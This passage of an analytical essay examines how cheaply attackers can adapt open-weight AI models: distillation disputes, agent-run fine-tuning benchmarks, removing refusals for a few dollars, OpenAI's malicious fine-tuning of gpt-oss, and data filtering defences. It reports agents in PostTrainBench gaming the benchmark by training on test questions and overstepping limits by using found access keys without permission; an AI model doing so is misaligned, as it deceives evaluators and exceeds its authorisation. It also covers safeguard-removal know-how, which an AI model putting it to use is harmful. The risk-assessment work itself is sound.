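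Distillation can also save compute. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to teams because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times. Lambert thinks Chinese companies use American models partly because getting around a ban on access is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips. The popularity of distillation therefore doesn't prove that data or know-how is what these companies lack most.

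### The dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

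American officials had already warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators replied that distillation is a standard technique. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete promises.

The reply is right about the technique. Anthropic itself says leading companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a newer use, adopted by most of them this year, in which a developer trains several specialist models and distills them into one. But the American complaint is mainly about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and Anthropic also says the three companies broke its rules on which countries can have access.

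It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The blogger Beren (2026) similarly argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation is useful but that losing it wouldn't hamper Chinese companies very much.

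In its accusation, Anthropic attributes just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He estimates that the other two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, compared with about 20 billion in the examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3. That much data could meaningfully improve a model, though Lambert doesn't consider it crucial to what the Chinese companies have achieved.

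Epoch AI's estimate gives the American claim somewhat more support. If "several times" means three, distillation would cover almost half of a tenfold gap, since a factor of three is about 1.6 doublings and a factor of ten is about 3.3. That would make it a major cause of the catch-up. But Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers use more reinforcement learning. He also points out that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to have been trained on its outputs. Distillation seems more likely to be one factor among several than the main reason for the catch-up, though nobody outside these companies knows how much data they took or what they did with it.

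Newcomers would lose more than established firms if the leading labs managed to stop distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products. Newcomers could still learn from open-weight models, as Thinking Machines did, because the developers of those models can't cut off access by closing accounts.

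### Can AI supply the missing skill?

AI models can now do much of the engineering themselves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has recently doubled roughly every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

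Another METR experiment measured how much recent AI progress helps a person with a typical engineering task. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The experiment was a pilot and did not include a group working without AI, against which the speed-up from either model would probably be larger.

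Models are weaker when success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The newest models are improving at this too. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were clearly below it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time is 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times what Google sees. Deciding what a frontier laboratory should try next looks more like this messy work than like METR's checkable tasks.

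A newcomer also has to keep up with leaders who use the same AI help. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Running thousands of AI systems as researchers takes a lot of compute, and the leaders have the most compute, along with stronger models they haven't released. If AI makes skilled engineering available to everyone, the number of chips could matter even more in the race to the frontier.

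### The smaller skill of adapting a model

Adapting a published model takes much less skill than building a new one, and AI agents can already do a good part of it alone. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small open-weight model that had only been pretrained. Each agent had one Nvidia H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to improve the model's score on a particular test, but was given no training data, starter code or suggested method. The study used four models, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each, and seven tests covering subjects such as mathematics, science, coding and health advice.

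In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Google model to write short programs. It found a dataset on the web and started training on about 203,000 examples, but ran out of time. It cut the number to 20,000, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and trained again. After nine hours and twenty minutes, the Google model's score had risen from 0 to 37.3 per cent. Using Claude cost $4.62, and renting the chip would have cost at most another $30 at the prices Rank and colleagues quote.

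Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from several Chinese universities and Alibaba, gives newer results on the same tests. The table shows scores in per cent, averaged across the four models. "Tool use" means turning a request into a correctly written command for another program. The overall score gives more weight to tests on which developers' own fine-tuning produces smaller gains.

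| Who did the fine-tuning | Overall | Tool use | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Nobody, but the model sees a few worked examples | 18.1 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, November 2026 | 36.2 | 94.4 | 26.4 |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2, November 2026 | 39.0 | 92.0 | 34.7 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 | 85.0 | 70.2 |

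In March the best agent was only five points ahead of the untrained models when those were shown a few examples. By November the lead had grown to 21 points. Agents now beat the developers' own versions at tool use, although official fine-tuning typically takes thousands of GPU-hours. This comparison slightly favors the agents, because they trained for one test while the developers wanted a model good at many things. Someone who wants a model for one purpose is in the same position as the agents.

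The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got the highest overall score, working within the TrainExplorer system. In this system, an agent chooses methods to try from a library of over 300 research papers, and other agents then change one part of the training at a time to see what helped. When the researchers switched off the library-based planning in a test on the smallest model, the score fell from 37.8 to 32.5. So some of the know-how that newcomers lack is available in writing, and an agent can find and apply it. Anyone can run GLM-5.2 on rented chips, so no company has to approve the project.

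Rank and colleagues found that agents sometimes cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a version of the model that its developer had already fine-tuned, or generating data without permission using access keys they had found. Downloading a finished model counts as cheating in a benchmark, but it may be the most sensible choice for someone who just needs a working model.

These experiments cover only a small part of what a frontier developer does. They didn't require the agents to pretrain a model, coordinate thousands of chips or invent a new method. But that small part is what matters for the radicalised student with under $1,000 and hardly any technical experience, and an agent could supply much of it for the price of a few meals. The student would still have to provide a suitable goal. Every PostTrainBench task came with an automatic test, and most concerned subjects with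 plenty of public training data. Someone who wants to teach a model a rare and dangerous skill may have neither the test nor the data, and without a reliable test an agent can't tell whether its changes have improved the model.

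## What does harmful fine-tuning of an open model cost, and what does it add?

Some people who fine-tune a published model for harm only want it to stop refusing. The model can already write a convincing scam email, for example, but its developer trained it to decline. Others want to specialise the model, making it better at work it can already partly do, such as finding flaws in software. The most ambitious want to give it an ability it lacks, either because its training data never covered the subject or because the task is too hard for a model of its quality.

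There is no sharp line between specialising a model and giving it a new ability, and an attacker may not know in advance which a project requires. Removing a model's refusals is clearly separate from both and costs a few dollars or nothing. A serious attempt to add abilities could cost over a million dollars and still achieve little.

### Ending refusals

Anyone with modest technical skill can cheaply remove the refusals from an open-weight model. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning and also reports how much compute the attacks used. On models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, an attack took between 1 and 1.83 GPU-hours. For comparison, the paper lists three projects that taught base models, which have been through pretraining only, to follow instructions. These used 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours on models with 7 billion to 13 billion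 parameters. An attacker could also get a compliant model by teaching a base model to follow instructions but never to refuse, though this would take roughly 270 to 1,400 times as much compute as removing the refusals from an existing model.

At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $2 to $4 instead of $1,000 to $5,000. The ratio is approximate because the projects used different chips. But compute clearly isn't a barrier to removing refusals from models of this size, since even if the price doubled, the radicalised student with less than $1,000 would pay under $10.

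Larger models cost more to fine-tune, though still not much. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, then the strongest open-weight language model, by researchers from Brown University, the Anthropic Fellows Program and elsewhere. They demonstrated harmful fine-tuning with less than $500 of compute. They also found that the unmodified Kimi K2.5 refused significantly fewer weapons-related requests than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, although its capabilities in those fields were similar, so an attacker may not need to fine-tune it at all for some requests.

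Many users don't pay for any of this, because they can download a model that somebody else has already modified. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, had more than 6,500 models in July with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 in May for the most popular type of modification alone, up from about 600 in 2024. According to the same story, removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but now it takes neither.

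These are counts of uploads, so they probably include many versions of the same few models. They don't show how many people use the models or for what. The modifications also vary in quality. One uploader says their version of GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model from August 2026, still refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards doesn't necessarily break that rule, since people have harmless reasons for wanting one. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Similar models stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves,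 but that free mass distribution is a different problem. Stricter moderation would therefore mostly affect people who lack the skill or patience to remove safeguards, and few who lack only the money.

Removing a model's refusals gives users access only to knowledge it already contained. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine", but the answers may not be useful. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* measures uplift as how much more the model gives a person than they could put together from ordinary public sources, so a confident but wrong answer provides none. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 in September, which Stokel-Walker also describes, show that a model can comply far more often than it succeeds. With its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request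 in one set of tests. In another set, it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, to find out how much more a well-funded attacker could get from it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. Until then, developers had mostly measured how often an open-weight model refused harmful requests as released, which reveals little about what people can do with it after release.

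Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect expert data on harmful subjects, and a compute budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Zhang's ranking of attackers by budget puts this attacker in the High tier, alongside the campaigns of the Conti ransomware gang. OpenAI put off estimating what such an attack would actually cost. The simulated attacker had better training software than almost any real one would, because the team used the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

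The team first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model's score on the science test GPQA held up. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to answer questions from a mix of public and internal datasets, some built with biosecurity experts. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for lab procedures. So the team created extra training data for that skill by having o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols for gpt-oss to find.

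The table shows the fine-tuned model's scores on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The expert scores come from OpenAI's model card and the study. An expert at the 80th percentile did better than four fifths of the experts tested.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write detailed answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
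| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on things known mainly to people in the field | 63% (80th percentile) | Above | One point above |
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix errors in published protocols | 42% (median) | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished protocols that scientists have used themselves | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

Fine-tuning raised the scores on many of the tests, and the model became very good at answering written questions. It still fell short on both tests of debugging, despite the extra data. That weakness is important because experiments often fail for reasons the instructions don't cover, which is when a novice would most need help. However, the tests are only proxies. Most of their questions are harmless in themselves, and none of the tests involved a person attempting laboratory work.

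OpenAI had classified o3 as below "High" capability in biology, a label it reserves for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Since the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, OpenAI concluded that it was also below the threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI's team. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these tests and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

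The team also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that were already available, to see what its release would add. The maliciously fine-tuned version was roughly level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions, its score was too close to those of R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to tell them apart. It was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss had already led before the malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues therefore thought that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk. The other models had not been through malicious fine-tuning, so their worst-case abilities were probably higher than these scores. That strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little, but it also suggests that the existing risk was higher than the comparison shows.

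Fine-tuning achieved even less in cybersecurity. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. On a separate set of professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. It scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but within the margin of error. The team also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together, and no model completed any of them unaided.

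### Why the attack fell short

One possible explanation is that the attacker needed more compute. The study gives some direct evidence against this. The team used more compute for inference by having many copies of the fine-tuned model answer each question of the tacit knowledge test independently, then taking the most common answer. Adding copies did not improve the score. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge that most of the copies lack.

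In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues let gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point and choose the best, and they also fine-tuned it on successful solutions by a stronger model. Neither method raised its score by more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts were more promising. They estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges given 367 attempts at each. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws in private, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would be likely to attract attention. Cheaper compute would therefore help most where an attacker can check each attempt automatically and nobody notices the failures.

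More fine-tuning of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped much either. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and adding the browser. Neither could help much with cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused in the cybersecurity tests, and even after training it didn't try to use the browser 74 per cent of the time. Browsing turned up something helpful in only 4 per cent of cases. The model failed mostly by misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling its tools, giving up on promising approaches too early and guessing, which have little to do with hacking itself. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in general skills like these, so a few hundred more puzzles made little difference.

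Data was also a limit. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as relatively small and incomplete. The sets included many cryptography puzzles, for instance, but no examples of real-world vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. They also note that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Spending a million dollars on GPU-hours does not replace specialists who know which mistakes people make in a laboratory, though an attacker could use some of that money to hire them.

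The base model's quality and the data therefore seem to have mattered more than the money. The study doesn't prove this, because the team did not repeat the attack with different budgets. They also list ways they may have underestimated a determined attacker. Better software around the model might have helped it keep track of long tasks. Further pretraining on the material OpenAI had filtered out might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning can't add.

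Compute still matters indirectly, because a better base model usually takes more pretraining compute, which the imagined attacker couldn't afford. But they can wait for a company to publish a better open model and then repeat the cheap fine-tuning on it.

Outside review improved the study. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including most of the urgent ones. It added the training data on protocol errors and reported refusals separately from real failures. METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, but OpenAI did not publish any. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far below the danger threshold either model was. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication.

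OpenAI also excluded better-resourced actors from the review. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could then download those weights for free and benefit from the start-up's data, expertise and compute. That may be a more realistic way for a poor group to get a specialised model than doing the work itself, and its likelihood can't be judged from the budget the study assumed for its attacker.

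### What has changed since August 2025

The best open-weight models are now much stronger than gpt-oss. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. An attacker who starts from GLM-5.2 gets that skill without fine-tuning. By contrast, OpenAI's simulated attacker could not bring gpt-oss up to the level of o3 even with fine-tuning.

Developers have also begun to specialise models themselves. Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai thought the model was capable enough that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls,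 and at first gave access only to selected security partners.

GLM-5.3's score suggests that training on cyber tasks can make a model better at them if the base model and practice environments are good enough and the budget is large enough. It is unclear how much of the score came from that training and how much from a better base model. Z.ai, which did the training, is a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in research compute, not a criminal gang. But once Z.ai had published the weights, a gang could use the model without paying for any of the training.

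Not all abilities have advanced equally. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, was still well behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The tests included a simulated 32-step attack on a network, which is much closer to a real intrusion than finding a single flaw.

The finding that gpt-oss fell short of o3 is therefore a poor guide to what the same attacker could do with a model from late 2026. The later version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, concludes that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited", but this may not hold for its successors. Wallace and colleagues warned about judging each new model only against existing open-weight models. A series of releases could each add a small amount of risk and together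 reach a dangerous level. They also expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High capability.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can make harmful fine-tuning harder by keeping dangerous material out of pretraining. The attacker then needs data and possibly much more training, because fine-tuning has to teach the model that material rather than just bring out what it learned in pretraining.

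*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models on 550 billion tokens each, some on an ordinary dataset and some on a version without documents related to biological threats. By the formula used earlier, pretraining one such model takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations. That would cost around $38,000 at a third of the peak speed of DeepSeek's chips and $2 per GPU-hour.

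The researchers filtered the data by searching every document for a list of suspicious terms. The stricter filter removed any document that contained enough of these terms, which was about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder filter used a small AI classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute needed for training.

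O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer to the original questions gave a score of 46 per cent, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they matched the unfiltered models on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

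The team then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the filtered models substantially resisted learning it. Earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining, tend to fail within a few hundred steps. Some fail even when the new training data has nothing to do with biology. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on encyclopedia articles, a leading defence of this kind quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained none of the missing knowledge.

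This attack was heavy by the standards of other experiments, but it took only 17 hours on two chips, or about $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. The fine-tuning used only about one token for every 1,800 in the models' pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands, at very little extra cost. They expect good data to be the bottleneck. The collection that supplied their fine-tuning text and test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and they suggest that an attacker might have to find expert help and spend tens of thousands of dollars to build something suitable, which is hundreds of times the cost of the compute. Nobody knows how good the data has to be for the attack to work, and an attacker with a mediocre dataset and a lot of cheap compute might still make some progress.

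Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied to it. The filtered models performed well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web may be able to make up for some of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model's help. Their reply is reasonable for a simple fact, but weaker for material that takes expertise to understand. An additional defence made the models worse at using such passages, but it failed when the researchers combined supplied passages with fine-tuning, as did every other defence they tried.

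The researchers also tried training the models on false biology during the last part of pretraining, expecting false information to be harder to correct than missing information. This worked no better than filtering, and often raised the models' test scores instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text about biology made the models better at guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data works for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. It doesn't reliably stop a model from producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, because neither requires rare facts. Much ordinary crime is probably similar. A scam email, for example, requires good writing, which a developer can't filter out.

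### Why OpenAI's filtering made so little difference

OpenAI had also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data, removing some hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets by about half, but the result was much less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology. The team concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect. They saw a possible upside in this, since an attacker might not gain much by putting the missing data back.

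The two findings are compatible. Halving the biology data leaves a model plenty of chances to learn the same facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and deliberately removed too many. Their comparison was also cleaner, because their models differed little except in the filtering, while gpt-oss and o4-mini were separate products. The tests differed too, since O'Brien and colleagues asked mostly for facts, while OpenAI's biology tests also required reasoning about what went wrong in an experiment, which a model can partly learn from other subjects. I think the thoroughness of the filtering is the most likely explanation, but nobody has tested it on a model as large as gpt-oss.

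*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), a follow-up, supports that explanation. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep it out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving the rest of biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, which also catches a medical sentence in an otherwise unrelated article. With document filtering, their largest model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. With token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

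The slowdown grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for developers of larger ones. But 1.8 billion parameters is less than a three-hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's total, so the trend would have to continue a long way to apply to models of that size. Undoing the filtering also takes less compute than the factor of 7,000 suggests, because an attacker starts with a model already trained on language and general science and only has to add the missing subject. When Rathi and Radford tried to restore the medical knowledge by fine-tuning, token filtering was about ten times more robust than a leading method for erasing knowledge after training. That is an improvement, but ten times a few dollars is still affordable for almost anyone who has the data.

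Several leading developers say they filter their pretraining data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. An attacker can also choose any published model, so careful filtering by one developer offers little protection if another releases an equally capable model without it.

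## How capable are open models, and what does it cost to run them?

Attackers without access to a closed model are limited to what the best open-weight model can do. Researchers usually describe how good that model is by the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and seven months. Running an open-weight model can cost anywhere from pennies for a few answers to about $30,000 a month in rented chips for a private copy of one of the largest models.

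### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take an open model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, so the lag was 93 days.

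The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot had unveiled K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Counting from then would give a lag of only 52 days, but nobody outside the company could download the model yet.

When closed developers make a large jump, open models can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar point about Z.ai's GLM-5.2, using a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, level with a version of GPT that was 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

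Epoch AI averages the lag over a longer period, from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on its index of many benchmarks and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date averaged four months. This rule is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-estimates of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months.

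Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows how much the choice of rule affects the measured lag. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Under the strict rule, it was therefore at least five months behind at release. But the margin of error on its score runs from 148 to 159, so under the lenient rule it can count as level with closed models newer than Gemini 3 Pro.

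### Why estimates differ, even for one model

Three groups measured how far behind GLM-5.2 was in the summer of 2026, and their estimates range from yaroslavvb's 3.4 months to nearly seven. In the comparisons described earlier, CAISI put the model six months behind overall but only four on cyber tasks.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives two estimates of how far open models trail the frontier on cyber tasks. The first comes from 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Someone like a data analyst could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest typically need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older.

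AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat.

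The choice of test can also hide a gap completely. The table shows some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and three closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics for schools (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Fixing reported software problems (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
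| Turning known browser flaws into attacks (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On the mathematics test, all four models score close to the maximum, so it can't separate them. In software, GLM-5.2 is 6 to 14 points behind on the public test but 19 to 38 points behind on CAISI's own unpublished test. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on the unpublished test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

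Epoch AI also points to evidence that open models tend to do worse on private tests. It suspects their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. If so, any lag calculated mostly from public tests is probably too short.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and use separate tests for each, because they argue that every test eventually becomes too easy. In each era, they say, a closed developer makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, and others then work out what it did and close the gap. They found that with each new era, open models have taken half as long to match the era's first closed model.

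That progress is measured against the first model of an era, which stays fixed while closed developers keep improving. The lag behind the latest closed models hasn't clearly shrunk. Epoch AI's average lag was three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its figure for early 2026. Raschka's figures for individual releases go up and down, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

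The lag also depends on very few companies. The best American open model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind by Raschka's method. If Chinese developers had published nothing, open models would have been about six months behind instead of three.

### Kimi K3 and the claim of near parity

After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, some analysts thought the gap had almost gone. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that it had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". K3 beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Raschka's figure of 95 days is nearly 14 weeks, so Fedasiuk's description was generous even on a general index.

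K3 did worse on cyber tasks. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on the same 32-step network attack. Within 100 million tokens it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

In a separate test on 41 known browser flaws, K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The two institutes did not use these results to estimate how many months K3 lags behind the best models.

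Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, estimates that the older GLM-5 is 5.7 months behind. Estimates of the lag on cyber tasks range from four to seven months, somewhat longer than most estimates for general ability.

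### What the lag leaves out

All these estimates count the lag from a closed model's release date. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that companies may have stronger unreleased models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, open models are three months further behind the best existing model than these estimates suggest.

But an attacker can't use those models either, and may not get full use of the released ones. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets these models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without saying why.

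The best open model may therefore be the most capable one available to someone whom companies with closed models would refuse or ban, even when it is months behind. Malicious fine-tuning can remove its remaining refusals at little cost. The lag matters more to defenders, who can use those months to prepare.

### What a private copy costs

To run a model at a useful speed, the chips have to hold all its weights in memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot stores at about 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so DigitalOcean calculates the memory needed as:

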